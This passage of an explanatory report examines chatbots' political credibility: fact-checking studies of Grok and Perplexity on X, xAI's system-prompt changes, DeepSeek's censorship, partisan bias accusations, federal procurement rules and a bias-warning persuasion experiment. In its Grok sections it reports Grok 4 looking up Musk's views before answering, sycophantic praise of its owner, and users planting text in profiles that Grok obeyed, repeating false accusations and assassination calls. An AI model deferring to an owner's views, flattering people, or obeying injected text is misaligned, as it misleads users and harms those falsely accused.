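For a headline at distance 5, such as a strongly pro-Republican headline read by a liberal, this comes to about −0.16. A chatbot the liberal considered conservative would raise their trust in the headline less than one they considered moderate. Liberals may have suspected the conservative chatbot of promoting its own side.

When He and colleagues compared the groups directly, the only clear difference was for politically distant headlines, where trust rose less with distant chatbots than with ones in the middle of the range. They found no significant differences for headlines close to the participant's own politics. For a headline at distance 1, the formula gives about +0.05, so confirmation from a distant chatbot would count for slightly more, as one would expect if people believed the chatbot because it had conceded a point to their side.

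In Study 2, He and colleagues write that trust in false headlines fell less when the headlines matched the participant's politics, as motivated reasoning would predict. But they report a positive coefficient for political distance (0.157), which in their model means that trust fell less when the headlines didn't match. This may be because participants already distrusted those headlines and had less trust to lose.

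Both chatbots drew on fact-checking sites and were usually right. Their politics might have mattered more if they had argued like partisans. A participant could recognise a chatbot as conservative, see that it cited Reuters Fact Check and still reasonably accept its verdict. The machine heuristic may also have helped persuade participants, though He and colleagues didn't measure it.

### When people know it is Grok

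Renault and colleagues tested the effect of real chatbot names in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, whereas Hegemann's "AI" label and He and colleagues' chatbots didn't use a name that people already associated with a public figure. Fact-checks by language models changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other research. But participants' reactions split by party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

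Participants therefore seem to have been responding to Grok's name, and probably to its connection with Elon Musk, as well as to the fact-check. People may assume a branded chatbot shares its owner's politics even if they would see an unnamed AI as neutral.

Perplexity's result is harder to interpret because people may think it is neutral, or they may not know enough about it to have a partisan opinion. It isn't among the seven chatbots in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Democrats in the experiment might also react differently if they learned that Perplexity supplies the technology for Truth Social's search tool. If unfamiliarity explains the result, a chatbot could lose this advantage as it becomes better known.

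A chatbot with a partisan reputation can still influence people. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT kept most of its corrective effect even when participants were warned that it was biased against their party. But those participants had a conversation with ChatGPT, while someone on X usually sees one short reply.

Grok's replies to fact-check requests on X often contain little evidence. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests for Grok to verify posts in January and February 2026. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the remaining 10% gave no evidence. By contrast, the chatbots in He and colleagues' experiment nearly always cited at least three sources. X users have less evidence to judge, so they may rely more on their opinion of the chatbot than the participants in that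 experiment did.

Users might still see Grok as more even-handed than professional fact-checkers because it often confirms what they ask about. Among posts that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of verdicts were "true" in a database of English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations. Professionals mostly choose doubtful claims to check, so a reader who sees only the results may conclude that they are always attacking someone. Nobody has tested whether this difference affects perceived neutrality, and Wack and Warren didn't observe whether users believed Grok's replies.

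### How accurate are the verdicts on X?

Whether people should believe these replies depends partly on how often they are right. The newest version of the paper by Renault and colleagues, from September 2026, has a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and two more authors. According to Wack and Warren, it counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, down from 1,671,841 in an earlier version. The researchers also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

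The 58% agreement rate is only slightly lower than the rate among the professionals themselves. Many posts are probably hard to classify because they mix true and false claims or leave out context. The earlier version, which used 100 posts, found a wider gap, with 54.5% agreement for the Grok account on X and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. In that version, Grok models that the researchers accessed directly did better than the account on X. The newer figure may therefore describe the model better than it describes the replies users saw.

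### Users who sort themselves by party

People can also avoid unwelcome corrections by choosing a chatbot they expect to agree with. Renault and colleagues found that on X, Grok has more Republican users and Perplexity has more Democratic ones. But Republicans asked more often about posts by other Republicans, so they weren't using Grok only to attack Democrats.

In He and colleagues' Study 2, most liberals (88.8%) and most conservatives (64.2%) also chose the chatbot that matched their politics. But more than a third of conservatives chose a chatbot whose listed sources included MSNBC and Mother Jones over one that listed Fox News and Breitbart. They may have wanted to hear the other side or considered those outlets more reliable for checking facts.

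Correct verdicts were only slightly more effective in Study 2, where people could choose a politically friendly chatbot, than in Study 1, where everyone used both. But the choice put conservatives at a disadvantage, because the right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled fewer true headlines. Even when the chatbot gave the correct verdict, conservatives in Study 2 ended up trusting true headlines from reputable outlets less than liberals did, although the two groups had started at about the same level. He and colleagues suggest that distrust of fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which both chatbots cited, may explain some of the partisan differences.

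If chatbots disagree often enough, Democrats and Republicans who ask different ones could come to believe different things, even though each group is following a fact-checker. In the February 2026 account of Renault and colleagues' work, Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings to 52.6% of the posts they both checked. They gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6%, and disagreed more mildly on the rest. When Wack and Warren asked a Perplexity model to judge a sample of posts that Grok had already checked, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These rates are higher partly because they leave out posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve.

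Political professionals' use of chatbots also differs by party. In a 2026 survey of campaign staff reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 82% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans used Claude, while 43% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans used ChatGPT. Grok's users were almost all Republicans. Campaign staff mostly use these tools for research, news monitoring and drafting, so they may choose them for reasons unrelated to perceived neutrality, such as what their colleagues use.

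This kind of sorting probably affects a minority of the general public so far. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 44% of American adults had used ChatGPT, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. Most people who use a chatbot therefore use one with no strong party identity. X is an exception because Grok is built into the platform and answers in public, so people who didn't choose it also read its replies.

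### A named chatbot against a named leader

None of these experiments fully reproduces what happens when Grok contradicts Trump or Musk in public. Hegemann used Trump's real statements, but presented them as posts by invented supporters, and the label didn't name a chatbot. Renault and colleagues named the chatbots, but their result is about the participant's party and the chatbot's name, not loyalty to a particular speaker. The study by He and colleagues used news headlines. A Republican might accept a chatbot's verdict on an unfamiliar headline but reject the same verdict on something Trump had said.

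A direct test would vary the chatbot's name and the speaker's name separately, while keeping the claim and the wording of the correction the same. This could show whether a correction of Musk is more convincing from Grok than from ChatGPT, as we might expect if people give more weight to statements against interest. The test would also need some claims on which the speaker is right, to check that people aren't just accepting any criticism of a politician they dislike.

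Such a test should measure opinions of the leader as well as belief in the claim, because people can stop believing a claim without changing their opinion of the leader who made it. Oscar Barrera and fellow economists studied French voters during the 2017 presidential campaign and found that fact-checks of Marine Le Pen's statements on immigration improved voters' knowledge but didn't reduce their support for her. A chatbot's correction might have the same effect, and people might also think less of the chatbot while accepting that it was right.

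The people who ask for corrections also differ from experimental participants. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort the requests to Grok, and it classed 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some of these users were mocking the person who had posted the claim, and had probably made up their minds already. Grok's answer could therefore matter more to other people reading the thread, but these studies of X didn't measure their beliefs.

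## What happens to credibility when the owner changes the answers?

xAI has repeatedly rewritten the instructions it gives its chatbot, Grok, sometimes in ways that suited Elon Musk's politics or reputation. When users discover such a change, they have reason to doubt Grok's other answers, including correct ones. Polls in Britain and the United States find unusually low opinions of Grok and xAI, but they can't separate the effect of these changes from other reasons people dislike the chatbot or its owner.

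### The first discoveries, February to May 2025

Czopek reports that in February 2025, users who asked Grok about misinformation and had it show its "thought process" found an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone and that Musk wasn't involved. According to Nolan, he also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

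If one employee acted alone, the line wasn't company policy, but one person could change what Grok told the public about its owner without review. Babuschkin argued that the system of open prompts had worked, though it was users who had done the checking.

Grok 3 had launched only days earlier, and its reception on Reddit was already divided. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared posts before and after major model releases. After Grok 3's release, the share of positive posts about xAI's models rose by 4.2 percentage points, while the share of negative posts rose by 8.0. Posts repeatedly mentioned Musk, both as the source of the promise of "truth-seeking" AI and in arguments about system prompts and censorship. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of the February instruction, and many of the complaints concerned reliability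 and access.

In May, Musk publicly rebuked Grok for trusting the mainstream media. Grok had told X users there was no evidence that foundations linked to George Soros and Bill Gates "hijack" federal grants, and had named The Atlantic and the BBC as credible sources. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI or Responsible Chatbot?*, Musk called this "embarrassing". He said the next version would be more sceptical of sources' claims about themselves. This was reasonable, since Grok had cited a denial from Soros's own foundation. But users also learn from a public rebuke which answers the owner wants. If Grok's answers later move in that direction, users may suspect that Musk ordered the change, even if the new answers are better.

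Days later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Users could see that something had changed without inspecting a prompt. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish the prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

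The baseball reply was less one-sided than the episode's reputation suggests. It called the claim of genocide in South Africa "highly debated" and noted that South African courts and officials had described it as "imagined". Experts rejected the claim outright, so "debated" gave it too much credit, but the reply didn't endorse it. The reply looked like propaganda mainly because nobody had asked about South Africa and Musk and Trump were promoting the claim at the time.

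Some readers connected the episode with the earlier one. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentioned February's instruction in discussing the South Africa replies and the suspicion that Musk or his lieutenants had interfered with Grok. The article disclosed that its author's boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a competitor. Without February's discovery, "unauthorized modification" might have sounded more like an isolated accident.

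### Biased media and antisemitic posts, July 2025

In June, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. The replies included false claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had killed millions. On July 4, he said that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

Grok's system prompt had changed too. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that an update about two months earlier had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The July version told it to treat subjective media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated.

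Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. In one answer, it said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt. That is plausible, but a few shared answers aren't enough to show a general shift, and Musk had just told people to look for one.

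On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, and xAI temporarily took it offline. Three explanations followed:

- In one of its posts, Grok credited "Elon's recent tweaks" with having "dialed down the woke filters", The Decoder reports.
- Musk blamed users' prompts, writing that Grok had been "too compliant" and too eager to please.
- xAI apologised and blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt that made Grok mirror the tone of posts on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

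Musk's explanation is compatible with xAI's, because a chatbot told to mirror other posts would be easy to provoke. Grok's own explanation was the weakest evidence, but it matched what critics already suspected and was easy to quote.

Outsiders could see some of the changes xAI made to fix Grok. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces edits to the prompt for Grok's replies on X. On July 9, xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. Three days later it added a softer version, which also encouraged "fair and rational criticisms". On July 15 it removed a passage that allowed vulgarity.

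Neumann and colleagues also write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July posts, but xAI gave that explanation in May, for an earlier episode. If researchers who study system prompts can confuse the two, ordinary users probably remember only that xAI keeps having to explain Grok's behaviour.

### Looking up the owner, praising him and accusing him

After xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, users who read its visible reasoning saw it search X for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on subjects such as the war in Gaza. xAI said nobody had told the model to do this. When asked for its opinion, the model had apparently reasoned that, as an xAI product, it should find out what the company or Musk had said.

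xAI responded with more instructions. The July 15 update told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) similarly tells the model, "Trust your own knowledge and values". These lines may have improved the answers, but they could hardly prove independence to a sceptic, because the owner's company had written them.

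In November 2025, Grok started praising Musk extravagantly, ranking him above Isaac Newton for genius and above Jesus Christ as a role model, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). Musk said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated it. Users did invite some of the praise by asking for absurd comparisons, but outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had also changed Grok. People who remembered Grok's earlier criticism of Musk could take the praise as a sign that the company had brought the chatbot under control.

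In August 2026, users manipulated Grok's answers about its owner by putting inflammatory text in their X profiles. Grok repeated the text, falsely accusing Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and calling for his assassination. It attributed this to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means planting text that a model will treat as an instruction. The explanation fits what users did, and nobody could plausibly claim that Musk had arranged the accusations.

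### Why correct answers lose credibility

Once users have discovered one hidden instruction, they can't be sure where else the company has intervened, or when it started. A simple calculation shows how this affects an answer that happens to be correct. Suppose a reader thinks a claim that favours Musk is as likely to be true as false. Left alone, Grok would judge such claims correctly 80% of the time. But there is some chance, *c*, that xAI has dictated the answer, in which case Grok always supports the claim. If Grok supports it, the reader should now believe it with probability:

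*belief = (c + 0.8 × (1 − c)) / (1 + c)*

The table shows the result for three levels of suspicion, along with how much the reader should believe Grok when it rejects the claim. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that xAI dictated the answer | Belief in an answer favouring Musk | Belief in an answer against Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 77% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |

If a discovery raises a reader's suspicion of interference from 5% to 50%, an answer that favours Musk loses most of its value, even if nobody interfered with it. The same is true of answers the reader accepted months earlier. Answers against Musk keep their full value because, in this example, xAI would never dictate one, so they can still persuade readers who no longer believe Grok's praise of its owner.

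The August 2026 episode weakens that exception, because if users can plant accusations against Musk, readers have to discount answers hostile to him too. The July 2025 instruction concerned the media in general, so suspicion could extend to any subject on which Musk and major news outlets disagree.

Nobody has tested this mechanism directly with Grok. In the closest experiment, by DiGiuseppe and Robison, a warning about partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. A leaked or published instruction might damage credibility more than a warning because it is specific and hard to deny, but it might also do less damage because most users never hear about it.

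### Can disclosure restore trust?

Babuschkin's defence of open prompts has some merit. If a company publishes its instructions, outsiders can catch an improper one and confirm its removal. A company that hides its prompts might make the same change without anyone noticing, so a company's public embarrassments can partly reflect its openness. Changing a prompt also isn't suspicious in itself. Neumann and colleagues note that Anthropic reversed its published instructions on sexual and violent creative writing within months, and that OpenAI edited a prompt to make GPT-4o less sycophantic. Readers have more reason to worry when a change benefits the owner.

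In a survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts and another 21% wanted it in certain situations. One of the most common reasons was to be confident that the company was being open. More than half wanted information about prompts when a system was updated, which would help them notice the kind of change xAI made in July. But only 27% wanted to see full prompts, and 40% agreed that political weaponisation was a valid concern about publishing them.

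These answers show what people say they want, not whether disclosure would restore their trust. The participants were also fairly knowledgeable, as only 12% had been completely unaware that system prompts exist. An experiment could show people a biased answer, then give some of them the prompt, an apology or both, and ask everyone how much they trust the next answer.

Admitting an error may limit the damage to credibility if people believe it was only an error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiences with false chatbot answers hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Many adjusted their trust depending on how important the question was. These were ordinary mistakes, which mainly cast doubt on a chatbot's expertise. People may be less forgiving of an instruction that protects the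 owner, because it casts doubt on whether the company can be trusted.

Published prompts also leave out changes made during training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers from February 2026 with Grok 4.3's from July. The content of the answers changed significantly, and the newer model was more likely to respond to conservatives. The direction of the change matched Musk's public statements, but the study couldn't determine whether xAI intended it.

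An average score can hide such a change. Suppose an old model refuses to give anyone a position on abortion, and researchers score each refusal as 5, the neutral point. A new model gives liberals answers scored 2 and conservatives answers scored 8. Both models average 5, so a user who relied on the published prompt and the average score could conclude that nothing had changed. The original comparison also can't be repeated, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

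### What surveys show about trust in Grok

The most useful tracking data come from Morning Consult, a polling company that asks Americans whether they trust various brands to do the right thing. In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) reports that xAI's net trust, the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it, fell by 5.5 points between April 2025 and April 2026, the largest fall among ten AI brands. Google's Gemini gained 6 points. However, none of the available surveys measures the effect of a particular episode.

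The fall is consistent with the episodes having damaged xAI's reputation, but Perplexity lost 5.4 points and Meta AI lost 5.0 without a comparable series of discovered instructions. The question was also about xAI, not Grok, and some people who know the chatbot may not recognise the company's name. 80% of respondents had no opinion of xAI. Of those who were aware of it, 37% distrusted it, making it the fifth most distrusted of 3,198 brands. Many people in this fairly small group may have heard of xAI through its controversies.

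In Britain, YouGov measures public opinion of brands on scales from −100 to +100. Grok scored −17.8 overall, compared with an average of −2.9 for AI brands. On quality, which YouGov uses as a measure of perceived accuracy, it scored −19.6, compared with −3.6. YouGov couldn't say whether Musk, Grok's controversies or both caused the low scores. The controversies also included deepfakes, so the scores don't isolate doubts about neutrality.

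Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries between June 5 and July 15, a period that overlapped with the July episode. ChatGPT had net trust (trust minus distrust) of +12, while the gap for most of the less familiar systems was probably too small to be meaningful. The published analysis doesn't compare answers from before and after the antisemitic posts. Even if it did, too few people outside the United States knew Grok well for a change there to be easy to detect.

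People's use of Grok doesn't show whether they find it credible. Many X users were still asking it to check posts in 2026, despite the previous year's episodes. Some may have trusted it, while others may have wanted support for an argument or used it because it was at hand. Laughlin found that Americans' overall use of chatbots kept rising after trust in AI companies began to fall in late 2025. Satisfaction ratings don't measure credibility either. Grok was near the bottom of an August 2026 satisfaction survey reported in TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*, but users may dislike a chatbot for many reasons besides bias.

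### DeepSeek and Chinese politics

The political limits of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, by contrast, were apparent from the start. When its R1 model became popular in January 2025, users found that it refused to answer some questions about sensitive subjects in Chinese politics, or deleted its answers partway through. Chinese regulations restrict what chatbots may say about these subjects, so users had an obvious explanation other than a rogue employee or a faulty update.

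Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that Reddit posts about DeepSeek's models grew from 119 before R1's release to 2,253 afterwards. The share of positive posts fell by 8.1 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 16.0, the worst change for any release they studied. Users objected to the censorship, but much of their anger concerned outages and failed access. They also admired R1's technical ability and low price, sometimes while complaining about its refusals.

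In the Reuters Institute survey, DeepSeek's net trust across the six countries was −4, the same as Meta AI's, and in Argentina it was +3. People may distrust DeepSeek because of censorship, privacy or its connection to China, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these reasons. In Morning Consult's American figures, DeepSeek fell only 1.5 points in the year to April 2026, compared with 5.5 for xAI, possibly because people had already taken DeepSeek's limits into account while xAI kept giving them new reasons for doubt. But the difference is small, and most Americans had no opinion of either company.

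A fixed, well-known restriction should be easier for users to allow for than unpredictable changes. Someone can ignore what DeepSeek says about the Tiananmen Square massacre and still trust it with code, or even with American politics, where readers saw no clear slant in its anonymous answers.

Users could also download R1 and run it on their own computers. This avoids the filters in DeepSeek's app, though not any political limits the model learned in training, and it prevents the company from changing the model without the user's knowledge. People who read Grok's replies on X lack this protection, because xAI can change the chatbot between one reply and the next.

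## What do public accusations of bias do?

Few people read a chatbot's system prompt or compare hundreds of its answers, so many probably first hear that it is biased from a politician, an activist or a rival company. These accusers disagree about which way chatbots lean and about what counts as bias. In the most direct experiment so far, a short warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it 28% less persuasive, although it still changed many people's minds.

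### "Woke AI"

The best-known accusation is that chatbots are "woke", meaning socially progressive. Elon Musk complained of left-wing bias in 2023, blaming "woke" training data and calling for a "TruthGPT". When President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in July 2025, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

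Conservative institutes have looked for evidence of bias. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, written for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) tested 20 conversational models in four ways. He counted how often they used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "balanced budget". He had another model classify their policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rate how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. He also gave them three political orientation quizzes. All four methods found a left lean overall.

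Each method has weaknesses. Rozado acknowledges that Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English, and the grading model came from OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ranked 17th of the 20 for neutrality. But the four methods don't share all the same faults, and their results fit the left lean that other researchers have measured and readers have perceived.

The report gives less support to Musk's explanation. Rozado found a much milder lean in models trained on raw text but not yet tuned for conversation. Tuning may therefore add much of the lean, though untuned models often answer incoherently, which makes their lean hard to measure. Such rankings also go out of date quickly. Rozado ranked two Gemini 1.5 models last for neutrality in January 2025, but later that year readers rated a newer Gemini model close to neutral.

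A more recent test tried to separate falsehood from opinion. *Artificial Ignorance* (Welborn, 2026), on the conservative site HotAir, includes James Agresti's account of it. The organisation Just Facts asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions it had designed to elicit falsehoods popular on the left or the right. In Agresti's example, the question was what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. All four chatbots chose the correct answer, less than 1%. The example illustrates the design but isn't evidence of bias, and the overall result would depend on which falsehoods Just Facts chose.

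### Discrimination and political money

Prominent Democrats have more often accused AI of reproducing discrimination. In January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT's release, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wrote that when people don't address human bias, "that bias gets automated". According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, President Biden's executive order on AI warned that irresponsible uses of the technology had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". As evidence, DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that found gender and racial bias in news written by language models.

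This accusation and the "woke AI" one can both be true because they rest on different measurements. A model could describe women or Black people unfairly and still favor Democratic policies. The two camps disagree mainly about the remedy. Trump's order treats it as a distortion to build concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into a model, whereas someone worried about discrimination might want developers to consider both. A company that adjusts its model to satisfy one camp can therefore give the other new evidence of bias.

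QuitGPT, a boycott that began in early February 2026, is about OpenAI's political connections more than ChatGPT's answers. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists started it after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports Trump. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an organiser calls the donation "the spark". Futurism reports that the activists also objected to the government's use of OpenAI's technology, including a recruitment tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

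The donations are public record, but they aren't evidence that ChatGPT favours Republicans. Readers who judged anonymous answers in 2025 saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models. According to Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, OpenAI calls its executives' donations personal and says the company itself has given nothing to such groups. The site also reports that the Brockmans gave another $25 million to a pro-AI network that backs candidates in both parties, so some of their giving may have been more about AI policy than about Trump.

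The size of the boycott is uncertain. Its organisers have claimed 17,000 signed pledges (reported by TechRadar), 700,000 supporters (Futurism) and more than 2.5 million participants by early March (Everything-PR), but they may not have counted the same thing each time. The campaign was still active in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as youth-led and concerned with OpenAI's power and ambitions.

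### "Truth-seeking" as a selling point

Musk has used the complaint about woke AI to advertise Grok. He calls it "truth-seeking", which implies that rival chatbots put something else ahead of the truth. The description is hard to test because it is about what Grok is meant to do, and a chatbot can be wrong even when its developers want it to be right.

Tests of political lean give the slogan mixed support. Rozado ranked an early version of Grok second of 20 for neutrality, though it was still somewhat left of centre. But the readers who judged anonymous answers in 2025 saw the second-strongest left slant in xAI's models, after OpenAI's. The slogan may still convince people who judge Grok by its name, or by screenshots in which it contradicts someone they dislike.

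### The White House order

Trump's order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, made "truth-seeking" a condition of selling language models to the government. It directs agencies to buy only models developed according to two "unbiased AI principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
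- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users prompt these or can readily see them.

The order cites three incidents without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. These failures are memorable, but two concern images, and none involves an ordinary policy question such as the minimum wage.

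The order's neutrality principle names only one forbidden "dogma": diversity, equity and inclusion. A model that promoted a right-wing dogma would also break the rule as written, but a company could reasonably guess that the administration was more likely to punish left-wing answers.

The rule is weaker than its title suggests because it exempts judgements that users can see. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a company could arguably sell an openly progressive or conservative model. The order also applies only to what the government buys. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

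### Rules for vendors

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It gives agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

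For some uses, agencies can also ask for system prompts, details of training and the results of bias tests. One such test compares a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics, such as requests to defend each party's tax policy. But Vought set no passing score, so officials must decide for themselves whether a model is neutral enough. His memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

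Agencies then wrote their own contract terms. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles". It covers purchases in which AI is a main function, and a vendor that breaks it can lose the contract. The department exempted the contractors that run its laboratories and other sites because it found the policy too complex to apply to research immediately.

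The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, went further at first and then retreated. Its June 2026 draft required contractors to ensure that models were "developed and monitored" according to the principles (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised it (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

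The final version of the GSA's AI acquisition policy, issued in late September, drops most of the language about unbiased principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias.

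In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, welcomes the cuts and says they reflect how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. Her objection also applies to the original order, since an official who rejects the mainstream account of a subject could call an accurate answer ideological.

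The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so formal rulemaking must still follow. The executive order still binds agencies in the meantime. Vought promises more public trust in AI in his title, but none of these rules includes a way to measure whether trust has risen. Federal testing might reassure some people, but others might take it as a sign that companies now shape their answers to please the president.

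### Warning people about ChatGPT

In an experiment that ran from December 2025 to January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how an accusation of bias affects a chatbot's influence. They first asked Americans to choose between opposing statements on six economic topics, which did not all suit one party and included rent control, trade deficits and whether tax cuts pay for themselves. They classed participants as holding a misconception if they at least moderately agreed with a statement that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists.

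Each of the 2,144 participants held at least one misconception and discussed one with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions. The table shows how much agreement with the misconception changed on a scale from 0 to 4.

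| Condition | What participants read first | Average change | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about bias | −1.20 | – |
| General warning | AI can be biased, though companies try to correct this | About the same as control | None detected |
| Light party warning | ChatGPT's training data favours the party they oppose | −0.93 | 23% |
| Strong party warning | The same claim, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

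The loss from the strong warning is the difference between the two changes as a share of the change in the control group:

*(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.34 / 1.20 ≈ 28%*

The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 40%. Complete reversals also became less common. In the control group, 34.4% of participants ended up not agreeing with the misconception at all or choosing the opposing statement, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning.

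The general warning changed the result by an estimated 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The data are also consistent with a loss of up to about 0.2 points, but both party warnings had significantly larger effects. People therefore seem to have reacted to hearing that ChatGPT favoured their opponents, not just to the word "bias". A company can probably add a general disclaimer without losing much influence, but the disclaimer may also do little to make users more careful.

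Both parties responded to the warnings, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The study also found no clear difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people who trusted AI and people who didn't.

### True facts, opposite impressions

The strong warning used only true information about Altman, but the researchers selected different facts for each party, making his company look Democratic-leaning to Republicans and Republican-leaning to Democrats. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House.

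The claims about training data are less clearly true. Such data includes both left-leaning and right-leaning material, but participants given the strong warning were also told that this material "causes" ChatGPT's answers to lean. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that research on the direction of such biases was still inconclusive.

Adding Altman's politics to the claim about training data increased the loss only from 23% to 28%. But no group read about Altman alone, and his politics might have mattered more to people who hadn't already read that the data was skewed. The small increase therefore doesn't show that a campaign like QuitGPT, which focuses on an executive's donations, would have little effect on how people judge ChatGPT's answers.

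### Why the warnings worked

DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to compare three explanations. Warned participants might have stopped making an effort, dismissed ChatGPT's evidence, or argued against it. The researchers measured effort by counting the words each person wrote. For the other two, a language model compared pairs of transcripts and chose the one in which the person was more argumentative or more dismissive. A statistical model then turned about 30 comparisons per transcript into a score, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

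People who had read the strong warning wrote and argued more, and they showed little sign of disengaging or becoming more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people defend their side against an opponent.

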